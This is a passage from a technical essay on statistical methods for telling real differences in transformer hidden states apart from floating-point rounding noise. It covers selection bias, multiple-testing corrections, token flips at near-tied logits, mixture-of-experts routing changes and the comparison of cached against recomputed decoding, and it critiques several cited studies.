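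Part of a false excess can reappear even in two fresh passes, because some positions are always more sensitive to rounding. Suppose the experimenter divides every difference by one pooled noise floor, and half of the variance in the logarithm of the ratio comes from differences between cells that persist across passes. The top 1% from the first draw would then have a typical ratio of 2.2 in the second, even if rounding caused every difference. Dividing by a floor measured in each cell removes this remaining excess.

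### Selection in interpretability research

In another brain-scanning demonstration, from 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis without a correction for multiple tests found voxels that appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), the best-known warning in interpretability, takes its title from that study and repeats the exercise with BERT, a small language model, with its trained weights replaced by random ones. The paper summarised the hidden states of 300 film reviews by their principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and tested whether each component at each layer correlated with the reviews' sentiment. A number of combinations were significant at the 5% level, as expected when many tests are run without correction.

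According to the paper, standard corrections remove this easy case. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network, so the paper recommends comparing findings with an explicit alternative computation, such as the same architecture with random weights. For a question about rounding, the right comparison is the same trained network run on the same text with only the rounding changed, because a random network's rounding noise may differ in size.

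Selection can affect the rounding test itself, as in *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026). The paper describes a recurrent language model that can run its whole stack of layers up to four times before it produces each token, with each layer mixing a little of its previous output into its next input. Aviss wanted to show that the hidden states changed between the first and second passes by more than bf16 rounding would explain. The data covered the first 10 generated tokens for each of 198 questions, or 1,980 positions, but the test used only 353 of them.

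Aviss chose these positions because their overlap between the first and fourth passes was below 0.976. Overlap is the share of the 1,024 largest coordinates that two hidden states have in common. The test divided the change in each coordinate by the coordinate's size times 2⁻⁷, the gap between 1 and the next larger bf16 number. Of these ratios, 91.3% were above 1, and their median was 15.4.

If rounding is the only source of the differences, selecting positions for low overlap also selects for large errors. Aviss anticipated the objection that this method selects positions with large changes and then finds large changes, and replied that the two measures are "structurally independent" because one concerns which coordinates are largest and the other how far they move. But rounding affects both, since larger errors move more coordinates across the boundary of the top 1,024. If the 5,376 coordinates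 follow a normal distribution, independent errors of 1%, 2% and 4% in each coordinate lower the overlap to about 0.991, 0.981 and 0.963.

The bias is probably too small to explain the result. In the pure-noise example, keeping the top 18% of cells would raise the typical ratio to 2.3, far below 15.4. The cut-off of 1 is a weaker part of the argument, because it allows for about one rounding rather than the error that accumulates over many layers. When only the batch size changed, the typical coordinate in Khatri's smaller Gemma model moved by four bf16 steps, a ratio of 2 to 4 on Aviss's scale. So rounding alone could push most coordinates above 1.

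The bigger problem with this selection is that it leaves most positions untested. Aviss applies the conclusion to all the hidden-state changes the paper describes, but 82% of the positions were never tested. The stable group had an average overlap of 0.990, about what errors of 1% would produce. Rounding is the most plausible explanation for much of the difference at these positions, so testing them was most important.

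The paper also reports p < 10⁻³⁰⁰, from a test that treats 117.6 million ratios as independent. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes this mistake of counting related measurements as separate observations. Lazic found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. Coordinates of one hidden state share the same input and earlier errors, as do layers and neighbouring tokens. Treating each question as one observation is more defensible. If the differences for all 198 questions had the same sign, a sign test would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰, which is still decisive, but only against the null hypothesis the experimenter chose.

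### Less obvious kinds of selection

**Layers and prompts.** *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* quotes an early study of brain waves whose time windows "were chosen after inspection of difference waves". Choosing the layers where two curves differ most is the same practice. In the pure-noise example, the largest ratio among the 32 layers at a single position is typically 3.3, and the largest among 100 prompts at a fixed layer would typically be 4.2.

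Choosing a direction gives an experimenter far more freedom to fit noise than choosing a layer. Suppose the experimenter averages the difference vectors of 100 texts, takes the direction of the average as v, and projects the same 100 differences onto v. If each difference is independent noise of length η, spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the average projection is η/10. Along a direction fixed in advance, the expected average would be zero, with a standard error of η/640. The fitted direction therefore shows an effect of 64 standard errors when there is no real effect. A real effect of length η/10 would produce the same average projection along a correctly chosen direction.

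Classifiers carry the same risk. As Kriegeskorte and colleagues explain, a flat boundary can separate n points in n − 1 dimensions no matter how they are labeled, unless the points all lie in a flat space of fewer dimensions. A linear probe on hidden states of 4,096 numbers can thus perfectly separate up to 4,097 states from two passes, even if they differ only by rounding. The probe's accuracy is informative only on states not used to train it.

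Rounding error changes the chosen token when it reverses the logit margin. If an experimenter keeps only the texts whose output changed, every one of them must show a margin shift at least as large as the original margin. The selection guarantees this shift, so it can't be evidence of a new computation.

Grouping positions by their first measurement has a related effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who find no overall effect of a treatment on a set of neurons, then split the neurons by their activity before treatment. The neurons that started low appear to respond by becoming more active. Chance alone could produce this, because values that happened to be low tend to rise when measured again. If an experimenter sorts positions into "stable" and "changing" groups in one comparison, the groups' measured differences will likewise move closer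 together in the next.

A control measured at the selected positions doesn't help if the selection used only one side of the comparison. Vul and colleagues discuss a study of jealousy in which activity in one brain region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, while another region showed the reverse. The study had chosen the first region for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women, so random data could have produced the same contrast. An experimenter makes the same mistake by choosing positions where the cached and recomputed states differ most, then measuring ordinary batch-size noise at those positions, because the selection inflates only the difference between cached and recomputed states.

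Ranking by relative difference also favours small denominators, which inflate ratios, especially in single coordinates. If changes and coordinates were unrelated normal variables, the 95th percentile of their ratio would be 12.7 times the median, whatever caused the changes. Aviss gives figures for four layers from the 16th onwards, where the 95th percentile was 9 to 15 times the median. The ratios in the hundreds at the top of that distribution are therefore not evidence of especially strong computation in those coordinates.

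### Choosing positions by an independent criterion

The simplest remedy is to choose positions by a rule that rounding can't influence.

1. Write down the rule before computing any differences. It might name the last prompt token, every fiftieth token, or every number in the text.
2. Apply the rule to noise-only pairs, and check that the chosen positions have no larger ratios than the others. If they do, measure the noise floor at the chosen positions.
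3. Test all the chosen positions together, or correct for their number.

Aviss could have used such a rule. At the first generated token, the overlap between the first and second passes was low for every question, averaging 0.635. Testing only that token would have given 198 positions, one per question, without any selection.

The second step is necessary because a selection criterion that looks neutral can still bias the test. Kriegeskorte and colleagues consider selecting voxels by their total response to A and B, then testing the difference between A and B. If the experiment has more data for A, the average for B is noisier, so a high total is more likely to come from an upward error in B than in A, and the test is biased in favour of B. Selecting positions by the average length of their hidden states in the two passes could cause a similar problem, because relative rounding error may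 depend on length.

### Selecting on one draw and testing on another

Sometimes the experimenter has no idea where to look and must use the data to choose positions. Vul and colleagues recommend using half of the data to select and the other half to measure. For hidden states, the two halves are two draws of rounding noise.

1. Run both kinds of pass once and choose the cells with the largest differences.
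2. Fix the list of cells and the statistic, for example the average logarithm of the difference over the whole list.
3. Run both kinds of pass again at other batch sizes, and check that the bits of both have changed.
4. Run noise-only passes and calculate the same statistic for their distances from the new baseline.
5. Rank the new difference among these noise-only values to get the p-value.

In the pure-noise example, the typical ratio of the top 1% would fall from 4.6 to 1.0. If an effect is real, the second draw also estimates its size without the winner's curse. Claims about each selected cell, rather than the whole list, require corrected p-values. With 20 cells and an overall threshold of 5%, each cell needs a p-value of at most 0.0025, which requires at least 399 noise draws.

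The two draws must have independent noise. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn against splitting a brain scan into odd and even images, because the noise in one image persists into the next. Splitting one pass into odd and even layers fails for the same reason. If every layer added an independent error of equal size to the residual stream, the accumulated errors after layers 16 and 32 would have a correlation of 0.71. Odd and even tokens don't have independent errors either, because attention passes errors from earlier tokens to later ones.

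An experimenter looking for a layer or direction expected to matter across many texts can split the texts instead. Cross-validation makes better use of a small collection by dividing it into, say, five parts and testing on each in turn. The experimenter has to repeat the selection each time, using only the other four parts.

### Applying the same search to pure noise

A maximum-statistic test keeps the search but gives the noise the same opportunity.

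1. Use one set of noise draws to calculate the median difference in each cell. These medians are the denominators of the ratios.
2. Calculate the ratio in every cell for the pass under test, and record the largest.
3. Do the same for a set of further noise-only passes, with the same baseline and denominators.
4. Rank the observed maximum among the noise maxima to get the p-value, as for a single position.

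In the pure-noise example, the largest ratio has to exceed about 16 to be significant at the 5% level. The ratio for a single cell chosen in advance would only have to exceed 2.6, so searching every cell makes real differences much harder to detect. With the higher cut-off, every cell that exceeds it counts as a finding, and the chance of any false findings is 5%.

The test needs no assumption about the shape of the noise or the dependence between cells, because every noise-only pass has the same tails and the same dependence between layers and tokens. The first and third steps must use separate noise draws. Otherwise, the denominators are computed partly from the same noise-only passes they are used to scale, and the resulting ratios are slightly too small.

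The same idea works for other selection rules. If the finding is the average ratio of the top 1%, the experimenter calculates that average in each noise-only pass. If it is an unbroken run of layers with high ratios, the experimenter finds the longest such run in each noise-only pass. Kriegeskorte and colleagues similarly measured the largest connected cluster of active voxels in 1,000 simulations that contained no effect.

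### Controlling the false discovery rate

When many cells may contain real differences, trying to avoid even one false finding can be unnecessarily strict. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among all findings. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this rate below a chosen level q.

1. Calculate a p-value for each of the n cells.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
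3. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/n.
4. Count the first k cells as findings.

With n = 65,536 cells and q = 5%, reporting 655 findings requires p-values no larger than 0.0005, which takes about 2,000 noise draws. With only 99 draws, the procedure yields no findings unless at least 13,108 cells, a fifth of the total, reach the smallest possible p-value.

| Test at the 5% level | Noise draws needed |
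|---|---|
| One position chosen in advance | 19 |
| One statistic over cells selected on an earlier draw | 19 |
| Maximum over all cells | 19, plus those used for the denominators |
| False discovery rate, with 655 findings | About 2,000 |
| Bonferroni correction for every cell | About 1.3 million |

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. It is valid however the tests depend on one another, but a search across a whole network involves so many tests that the correction leaves too little power to detect real differences. The maximum-statistic test is usually the better choice for such a search.

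The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds if the tests are independent, or if they have a form of positive dependence in which a high value in one cell makes high values in others more likely. Tests across tokens and layers probably meet the second condition roughly, because errors travel forward through attention and the residual stream, but nobody has proved this for transformers. A more conservative version allows any dependence by dividing the threshold q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, where n is the number of cells. For 65,536 cells this sum is about 11.7, which reduces a 5% threshold to 0.43%.

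The false discovery rate is an average over possible experiments, so even where the guarantee holds, strong dependence can also concentrate the false findings in a few of them. If one early rounding error spreads to every later token, most experiments may have no false findings and a few may have thousands. An experimenter who finds hundreds of neighbouring cells at once should therefore repeat the analysis on a fresh draw before counting them as separate results.

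### When selection does no harm

Looking for the largest differences is a good way to find a hypothesis, such as that a cache fails at the first token after a paragraph break. The experimenter then tests the hypothesis on new texts with new rounding. Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe the data that suggested the hypothesis as used up. An engineer looking for a bug can also start with the cell that has the largest difference, because the evidence will be the faulty code itself.

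Choosing positions by the size of their differences does no harm when there is no rounding noise. If batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical bits, one nonzero cell refutes the null hypothesis, however the experimenter found it. The selection bias can also be too small to matter. In fp32, a real difference may be thousands of times larger than rounding noise, so an inflation by a factor of 12, or even 40, would not change the conclusion.

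A paper may also show its most striking position as an illustration if it states how the position was found and takes its estimates from other data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues are stricter about plots that appear to present evidence. They regard publishing a biased estimate as a last resort, and suggest marking each affected bar in a graph so that readers don't draw conclusions from its height.

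## When does rounding noise become a different computation?

Most operations in a transformer turn a small change in input into a small change in output, but a few select among candidates. Greedy decoding selects the token with the highest score, and a mixture-of-experts layer selects the few experts with the highest scores. Some models also use sparse attention, which selects the earlier tokens that a new token may attend to. If two candidates are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one is selected. The two passes then carry out different computations, and their hidden states can differ by far more than rounding error.

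### When does a token change?

Suppose token a has the highest score in the first pass and token b the second highest. The logit margin is m = z_a − z_b. In the second pass, rounding changes the two scores by e_a and e_b. Token b overtakes token a exactly when

e_b − e_a > m.

Du and colleagues prove the general version, in which the chosen token changes if any competing token meets this condition with its own margin. Only the difference between the two errors matters, so raising both scores equally has no effect.

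For example, suppose the top two tokens have scores of 18.30 and 18.27, a margin of 0.03. Rounding errors of −0.020 and +0.025 change the scores to 18.280 and 18.295, so the model picks the second token instead of the first. With a margin of 0.3, the same errors would not change which token it picks.

Du and colleagues found that a typical score in TinyLlama differed by 0.026 between bf16 and fp16 runs. If the errors in two scores are independent, the error in the gap between them is typically √2 × 0.026, or 0.037. We can roughly estimate the chance that the token changes by treating this error as normally distributed.

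| Margin | Chance that the runner-up overtakes |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39% |
| 0.03 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | less than 10⁻¹⁵ |

Because bf16 scores are coarse, the two leading candidate tokens sometimes tie exactly. The program then breaks the tie by a fixed rule, such as taking the lower token ID.

Yuan and colleagues show a case in which two bf16 runs of a model diverged. One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The log of the ratio of two tokens' probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so that difference was 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. Since bf16 values between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, a single rounding of a logit in that range may have decided which word came next.

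### How often do bf16 and fp16 outputs differ?

Du and colleagues ran six models on 100 school math problems each, once in bf16 and once in fp16, on the same GPU with greedy decoding. They then repeated the runs with a repair that recalculated the final projection in fp32 whenever the margin was below 0.001.

| Model | Outputs that differ | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49% | 41% |
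| TinyLlama-1.1B | 59% | 37% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (mixture of experts) | 66% | 56% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 100% | 100% |

Some of these differences come from how the weights were rounded, not from rounding during the run. When both versions of TinyLlama computed in fp32 but kept their differently rounded 16-bit weights, 12% of the outputs still differed.

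In TinyLlama, the median margin was exactly zero at the first differing token, compared with 2.69 at the comparison steps in prompts whose outputs agreed. A second analysis, which chose the steps differently, gives 0.039 and 5.7. This gap is less informative than it looks because, by the flip condition, a small error can change the token only where the margin is small.

The hidden-state error was no larger where the token changed. After the last layer, the difference between the bf16 and fp16 states had an average length of 1.02 in diverging prompts and 1.14 in agreeing ones. The part of the error that separates the two leading tokens was also about the same size, 0.025 against 0.026. An equivalence test with a tolerance of half a standard deviation supported this for TinyLlama (p = 0.014) and for Qwen2.5-3B (p = 0.006). Checking the positions with the largest hidden-state differences is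 therefore not a good way to find changed tokens.

The output token did tend to emerge in later layers for diverging prompts. Du and colleagues applied the final projection to the hidden states of earlier layers. By the next-to-last layer, the eventual bf16 token already had the highest score in 90% of agreeing prompts but only 39% of diverging ones.

### Does a larger error change more answers?

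Within one model and format, rounding errors vary little in size but margins vary enormously, so the margin determines which tokens change. Between formats, the errors also differ in size, which strongly affects how many answers change. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of arithmetic with an fp32 reference on 4,500 medical, legal and financial problems. Its results for Qwen3-14B are below, where the typical error is the square root of the paper's mean squared error.

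| Arithmetic | Typical error per entry of the final hidden state | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 0.036 | 8.0% |
| fp16 | 0.0051 | 3.8% |
| TF32 | 0.0035 | 2.1% |
| HEAL | 0.00011 | 0.07% |
| fp32 | 0.000013 | 0.01% |

HEAL, the paper's own method, stores queries, keys and values as 16-bit integers and splits the inputs of matrix multiplications into pairs of fp16 numbers. Compared with bf16 on an A100, HEAL took 2.2 times as long per token and fp32 took 12 times as long.

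In Zhu and colleagues' averages, the share of changed answers looks roughly proportional to the error. From fp16 to HEAL, the error falls 45-fold and the share of changed answers falls 55-fold. We would expect this if small margins are spread evenly near zero, because halving the error would then halve the number of margins it can overcome. Zhu and colleagues instead describe a threshold below which errors are harmless and above which answers change suddenly, but a proportional relationship can look like a threshold when the errors span several orders of magnitude. From bf16 to fp16, the error falls sevenfold but the changes fall only about twofold, probably because most bf16 texts already diverge somewhere, so more error can't add many new cases.

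### Where does the error that changes a token come from?

Du and colleagues estimate that the final projection causes 97.6% of the error in the scores. This is probably far too high, because they assume that the projection rounds to 16 bits at every addition. Zhu and colleagues inspected GPU instructions and confirmed that the main kernels keep their totals in fp32 and round only the stored result. That single rounding typically changes the scores by 0.16%, but TinyLlama's scores differed by 0.50%, so it would explain only about a tenth of the squared difference. The rest would come from earlier layers and the differently rounded weights.

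To locate the cause more directly, Du and colleagues ran grafting experiments on 34 prompts whose token changed even when they recomputed the whole text in one pass. They ran the bf16 model, replaced one layer's output with the fp16 version, and ran the remaining layers in bf16. Replacing the output of a single layer among the first 21 produced the fp16 token in about 36% of cases on average. The figure was 65% for the last layer and 71% for the final normalisation.

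They conclude that the last stages are mainly responsible. But the final hidden state contains the effects of every earlier layer. In exact arithmetic, transplanting it would reproduce the other pass's scores no matter where the difference arose, as long as the output weights were the same. An earlier transplant leaves more bf16 layers in which new rounding errors can arise. Errors that accumulate gradually through the whole network would therefore produce the same rise towards the end.

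The 36% is also hard to interpret because almost any small disturbance can reverse a near-tie. Even replacing the embeddings, before the first layer, produced the fp16 token in 29% of cases. Without transplants of random differences of the same length, nobody can tell how much of the effect comes from the content of the fp16 state.

Another experiment swapped the KV caches of the fp16 and bf16 runs at the first token where they differed. With the fp16 cache, the bf16 model produced the fp16 token in 47% of 59 cases. With the bf16 cache, the fp16 model produced the bf16 token in 36%. Rounding errors stored in the cache from earlier tokens can therefore contribute to a change of token, although this experiment also lacked a random control.

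The flip condition follows from algebra and holds for every model, but the repair based on it works only in some settings. The repair's threshold of 0.001 is far below the gap between neighbouring bf16 scores of ordinary size, so in bf16 the repair acts almost only on exact ties. In TinyLlama, it acted on 30 of the 59 diverging prompts, the same number that had a margin of exactly zero, and made 22 of them agree. The benefit disappeared at a batch size of 8. When Du and colleagues converted all of TinyLlama's linear layers to 8-bit floating point, 90% of the outputs diverged from bf16 and the repair recovered only one prompt in 100.

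It also failed completely on the DeepSeek model in the table, where 86% of outputs diverged within the first nine tokens. Several Qwen-based models produced unstable and sometimes NaN values in fp16. Their divergence looks more like Gemma's overflow problem than accumulated small rounding errors.

### How does one changed token affect the rest of the text?

Once the two runs generate different tokens, those tokens become part of the input for every later token, so the runs usually stay different. In Khatri's bf16 batch-size comparisons, the share of texts with a different token rose from 2.1% at the first generated token to 25% at position 20. In fp16, it rose from 0.4% to 3.6%. In fp32, none of the compared tokens differed in any of the three models.

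Near-ties do not occur at a constant rate in real texts. If they did, a chance of about 1.4% per token would produce the 25%, and 94% of texts would differ after 200 tokens. In Du and colleagues' tests of TinyLlama, 59% of outputs differed on school mathematics and 56% on competition problems, although the competition answers were more than three times as long.

Khatri's probes show that it is misleading to mix texts that have diverged with texts that have not. Each probe classified both runs, and the results combine changes in batch size with changes in number format.

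| Position the probe reads | Verdicts that change, same tokens | Verdicts that change, different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Generated token 5 | 0.12% | 3.8% |
| Generated token 10 | 0.13% | 7.5% |
| Generated token 20 | 0.15% | 12.9% |

At the last prompt token, where both runs had read identical text, 0.08% of verdicts changed. The probes were therefore robust to rounding, and most changed verdicts came from changes in the text. The small rates in the middle column may still be too high, because Khatri recorded tokens only at the first, fifth, tenth and twentieth positions, and some texts counted as identical may have differed in between.

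The same bf16 batch-size change at the prompt changed 2.1% of the model's next tokens but only 0.14% of the probes' verdicts. Khatri attributes the difference to margins, since a probe separates two classes that are usually far apart, while a model ranks around 100,000 tokens and often has two close candidates at the top.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmarks. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation across the set-ups.

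| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, bf16 | Accuracy, fp32 | Response length, bf16 | Response length, fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24 | 9.2 points | 0 | 9,190 tokens | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.0 points | 0.1 points | 2,774 tokens | 139 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME'24 | 1.9 points | 0 | 119 tokens | 0 |

The 9.2 points are less dramatic than they sound because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. The comparison between models is also uneven, since the reasoning model could write up to 32,768 tokens and the ordinary one only 2,048. But the formats clearly differ. On MATH500, the reasoning model's texts diverged for over 90% of the problems in bf16 and 2.2% in fp32.

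Rounding can change the text a model writes without changing its answer. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote programs for the HumanEval benchmark, Du and colleagues found that 74% of the texts differed between bf16 and fp16, but 97.6% of the programs had the same test result. On mathematics, 19 of 100 answers changed between right and wrong, although accuracy only rose from 27% to 28%.

### When does a router pick another expert?

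A router scores all the experts for each token and keeps the best k. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) defines the routing margin as the gap between the k-th and the (k + 1)-th score. If every score moves by less than half this margin, the chosen set cannot change. In an example from *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of training software, one program sends a token to experts 2 and 7 and another sends it to experts 2 and 8.

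The model makes this choice for every token in every mixture-of-experts layer, so the chance of at least one change grows with the number of layers. If a model had 32 such layers and each choice had an independent 1% chance of changing, about 28% of tokens would go to at least one different expert.

The best evidence that near-ties cause these changes comes from training. In *MoE Pretraining*, a study unrelated to Detent, Xin (2026) trained small models several times from the same starting point, changing only how the work was divided between processes. After eight steps, when a routing choice that had changed was paired at random with one that hadn't, the changed choice had the smaller margin 97–100% of the time. By the end of training, 92% of the choices differed, but so did the weights, so only the early steps resemble a comparison of two passes through one model.

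Near-ties become more common as the number of experts grows. Xin called a choice a near-tie if the margin was below 1% of the spread of that token's scores. By this definition, 2.7% of choices were near-ties with 8 experts and 23% were with 64.

At a near-tie, two experts have almost the same weight g, so swapping them changes the layer's output by about g(E_new − E_old), where E_new and E_old are their outputs. This change does not shrink with the rounding error that caused it. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) compared the outputs of different expert sets for the same hidden state, in models made by merging other models' weights. The experts that entered and left had nearly unrelated outputs, with average cosines below 0.1. The combined outputs of the two sets were still similar, with average cosines of 0.90 to 0.98, and more similar than those of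 random sets matched for size, overlap and weights.

For vectors of equal length, these cosines correspond to a relative difference of 22% to 46% in the layer's output. If that output is about 5% as long as the hidden state, as in TinyLlama, the hidden state moves by 1% to 2%. A changed expert can therefore look like ordinary rounding noise in bf16, but in fp32 the difference would be tens of thousands of times larger than the noise. Du and colleagues suggest that routing changes are rare in OLMoE or occur mostly at near-tied tokens, but they inferred this from the success of their repair and did not record the routing.

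An experimenter can remove the effect by forcing both passes to use the same experts. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) records which experts each token used during generation and reuses them in the training pass, which still calculates its own weights for those experts. In *Relax*, this reduced the mismatch between the generation and training programs' log-probabilities by about 38% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The remaining mismatch has other sources, such as ordinary rounding.

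### Comparing passes that read the same tokens

Once the texts differ, comparing hidden states at the same position mostly measures the difference between two tokens. There are two ways to avoid this.

The simplest approach is to stop the comparison at the first differing token. If the runs first disagree on the tenth generated token, the hidden states that produced that token are still comparable, because both runs had read the same nine tokens before it. The states at the tenth token are not comparable, because the runs read different tokens there. Comparing the complete lists of token IDs is safest, since checking only a few positions can miss a change.

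Stopping early also affects which texts remain at late positions. Texts that still agree after 200 tokens are the ones with few near-ties, so they may be unusually predictable. Results for late positions then describe these texts rather than the original sample.

Teacher forcing avoids the selection. The experimenter generates a text once and feeds it to both passes, regardless of which tokens each would have produced. Zhu and colleagues compared number formats this way. Khatri suggests that monitors reprocess the finished text in a fixed set-up before applying a probe.

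When both passes are fed the same forced tokens, rounding can't change the text. To learn how often rounding would change a server's answers, the experimenter has to let both passes generate freely and compare the results.

### Does the difference do anything?

A transplant test measures whether a difference affects the output. It works best in fp32, where little new rounding error interferes.

1. Run both passes on the same tokens, and record the hidden states h and h′ at one layer and position.
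2. Repeat the first pass with h′ in place of h, and measure the change in the logit margin.
3. Do the same with h + r, where r is a random vector with the same length as h′ − h. Use at least 99 different random vectors.
4. Rank the size of the transplant's effect among the random effects to get a p-value, as in the test against rounding noise.

The random control vector has to be the same length as the difference between the hidden states, because any sufficiently large change will affect the output. Suppose the margin depends on the final hidden state only through one direction, and moving the state by 1 in that direction lowers the margin by 1. A difference of length 1 in that direction would reverse a margin of 0.1. A random vector of the same length in 4,096 dimensions typically changes the margin by 1/64, or about 0.016, and would almost never reverse it.

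Random vectors alone are too weak a control. Rounding errors are largest along the directions in which hidden states vary most, and the model may be more sensitive to those directions, so a pure rounding difference could have a larger effect than the random vectors. The experimenter should therefore add a second control, using differences from noise-only passes at the same layer and position, rescaled to the length of h′ − h. If the transplant has no larger effect than these differences, the direction of ordinary rounding error is enough to explain its effect.

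To catch mistakes in the procedure, the experimenter should replace h with an exact copy of itself and confirm that every bit of the output stays the same. In a 16-bit format, the experimenter should also measure the length of each inserted difference after rounding, because rounding can distort or erase a small difference. The reverse transplant, which puts h into the second pass, shows whether removing the difference restores the first pass's output.

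### If the transplant has no effect

A null result applies only to the place, output and texts that the experimenter tested. If the passes differ at many positions, replacing the state at one position leaves the other states unchanged, and later tokens can still get the same information from them. Replacing the states at all the affected positions together is a stronger test.

The choice of output to measure matters too. If a transplant reduces the margin from 5 to 3, it has a clear effect, but the token stays the same, so counting changed tokens would miss it.

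Rounding may also erase a real difference before it reaches the output, as it did with the smallest perturbations in Islam and colleagues' experiments. A test that shows no difference in bf16 might therefore show one in fp32.

Two passes can produce equal outputs through different internal computations. *Router Drift Control* (2026) gives the example of two experts that happen to return the same vector for a token. If their routing weights are equal, swapping one expert for the other changes which parameters the model uses but leaves every token probability unchanged, so only a record of the routing would reveal the swap.

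Finally, a transplant may change a later token even if the next token stays the same. Replacing a hidden state below the last layer changes the keys and values that later layers store for that token, and later tokens attend to these. To check for this, the experimenter can force the same continuation after each transplant and measure the margins at the following tokens too.

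## Is decoding from a cache a different computation from recomputing the text?

In exact arithmetic, decoding from a cache and recomputing the text are the same computation, because the stored keys and values are the ones a fresh pass would calculate. On real hardware the two passes often round differently, so their hidden states differ slightly and a token occasionally changes. Two papers from 2026 seem to contradict each other about this. Chodavarapu and Xu report that the cached and uncached runs produced different texts in all 31,500 pairs in fp16, and they attribute this to rounding. Qasim and colleagues report that removing the cache changed no tokens in six models. Neither paper cites the other, and each claims more than its experiments show.

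### The two experiments

Without a cache, the model processes the whole text again at every step.

| | Chodavarapu and Xu | Qasim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B | Six, with 135 million to 4 billion parameters |
| Format and hardware | fp16, Nvidia H100 | bf16, Apple M3 Max |
| Texts | 700 GSM8K problems, up to 128 new tokens | One prompt, 30 new tokens |
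| Choice of tokens | Greedy and two kinds of random sampling | Greedy |
| Texts that differed | 31,500 of 31,500 | 0 of 6 |

The first study reached 31,500 pairs by running each problem with five random seeds, three ways of choosing tokens and three models. One of those ways, greedy decoding, uses no random numbers, and Chodavarapu and Xu had made those runs reproducible to the last bit, so all five seeds gave the same result. That leaves 23,100 distinct pairs, which are more than enough to show that the two programs produced different texts, but they don't establish that rounding caused the difference.

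### Is the fp16 difference small enough to be rounding?

Chodavarapu and Xu also compared hidden states early in generation, on a subset of problems with high divergence. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of c, their relative difference is at least √(1 − c²), whatever their lengths. The conversions below use this formula and are not from the paper.

| Model and layer | Cosine | Smallest possible relative difference | In units of u |
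|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, first layer | 0.015 | 1.00 | 2,000 |
| LLaMA-2, first layer | 0.49 | 0.87 | 1,800 |
| Gemma, first layer | 0.85 | 0.53 | 1,100 |
| Gemma, layer 13 | 0.009 | 1.00 | 2,000 |

When Khatri changed only the batch size in fp16, the typical difference for Llama-3.1-8B was about 3.5u. Khatri used other models, and a cached step may differ from a change of batch size, but neither is likely to explain a noise ratio of several hundred. Chodavarapu and Xu estimate the error in one fp16 dot product at 0.036%, which is less than 1u. That error would have to grow almost 3,000-fold within a single layer to reach a relative difference of 1.

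They suggest that shared attention heads amplify the error. In Mistral, four query heads use the same keys and values, so they inherit the same rounding errors. But four identical errors add up to only twice as much as four independent errors of the same size. The differences between models don't fit this explanation either. LLaMA-2-7B shares no heads, yet its difference grew 105-fold from the first layer to the second, compared with 35-fold in Mistral. Gemma shares heads and showed no jump.

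Passes that process different tokens typically have a relative difference near 1. In Khatri's bf16 runs at the twentieth generated token, 74% of the differences after the third layer were below about 0.03, 1.5% were between about 0.03 and 0.3, and 24% were between 0.3 and 3. The share of differences above 0.1 nearly matched the share of tokens that had changed.

The passes in the fp16 study had probably also produced different tokens. In each model, at least half of the pairs had different tokens at the first step that Chodavarapu and Xu counted, one step before they measured the hidden states. Even the last pairs to diverge seem to have done so early. The average KL divergence was at most 4.3% higher for the first third of pairs to diverge than for the last third. If the KL divergence is near zero before the texts diverge and steady afterwards, a gap of 4.3% over 128 steps means that the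 last third diverged only about five tokens later.

Different tokens would explain why the hidden states differed, but not why the tokens differed so early. Chodavarapu and Xu report that prefill gave identical hidden states at every layer in both passes. The first generated token comes from those states, so greedy decoding must choose the same one. But according to a figure caption, most changes occur at the first generated token. If the count instead starts at the first step that uses the cache, rounding would have had to change the next token in at least half of the pairs. In Khatri's fp16 runs, changing the batch size altered the first token in only 0.4% of texts.

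### Which result does the fp32 rerun explain?

The best evidence for rounding in the fp16 study is a rerun in fp32, in which no token changed. The fp16 results given for comparison in the same table are very different from those of the main experiment.

| | Main experiment, fp16 | Comparison run, fp16 | Comparison run, fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems per model | 700 | 600 | 600 |
| New tokens | Up to 128 | 32 | 32 |
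| Mean KL divergence | 10.7 to 12.8 | 0.11 to 0.12 | About 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Changes | Every text | 1.03% to 1.15% | None |

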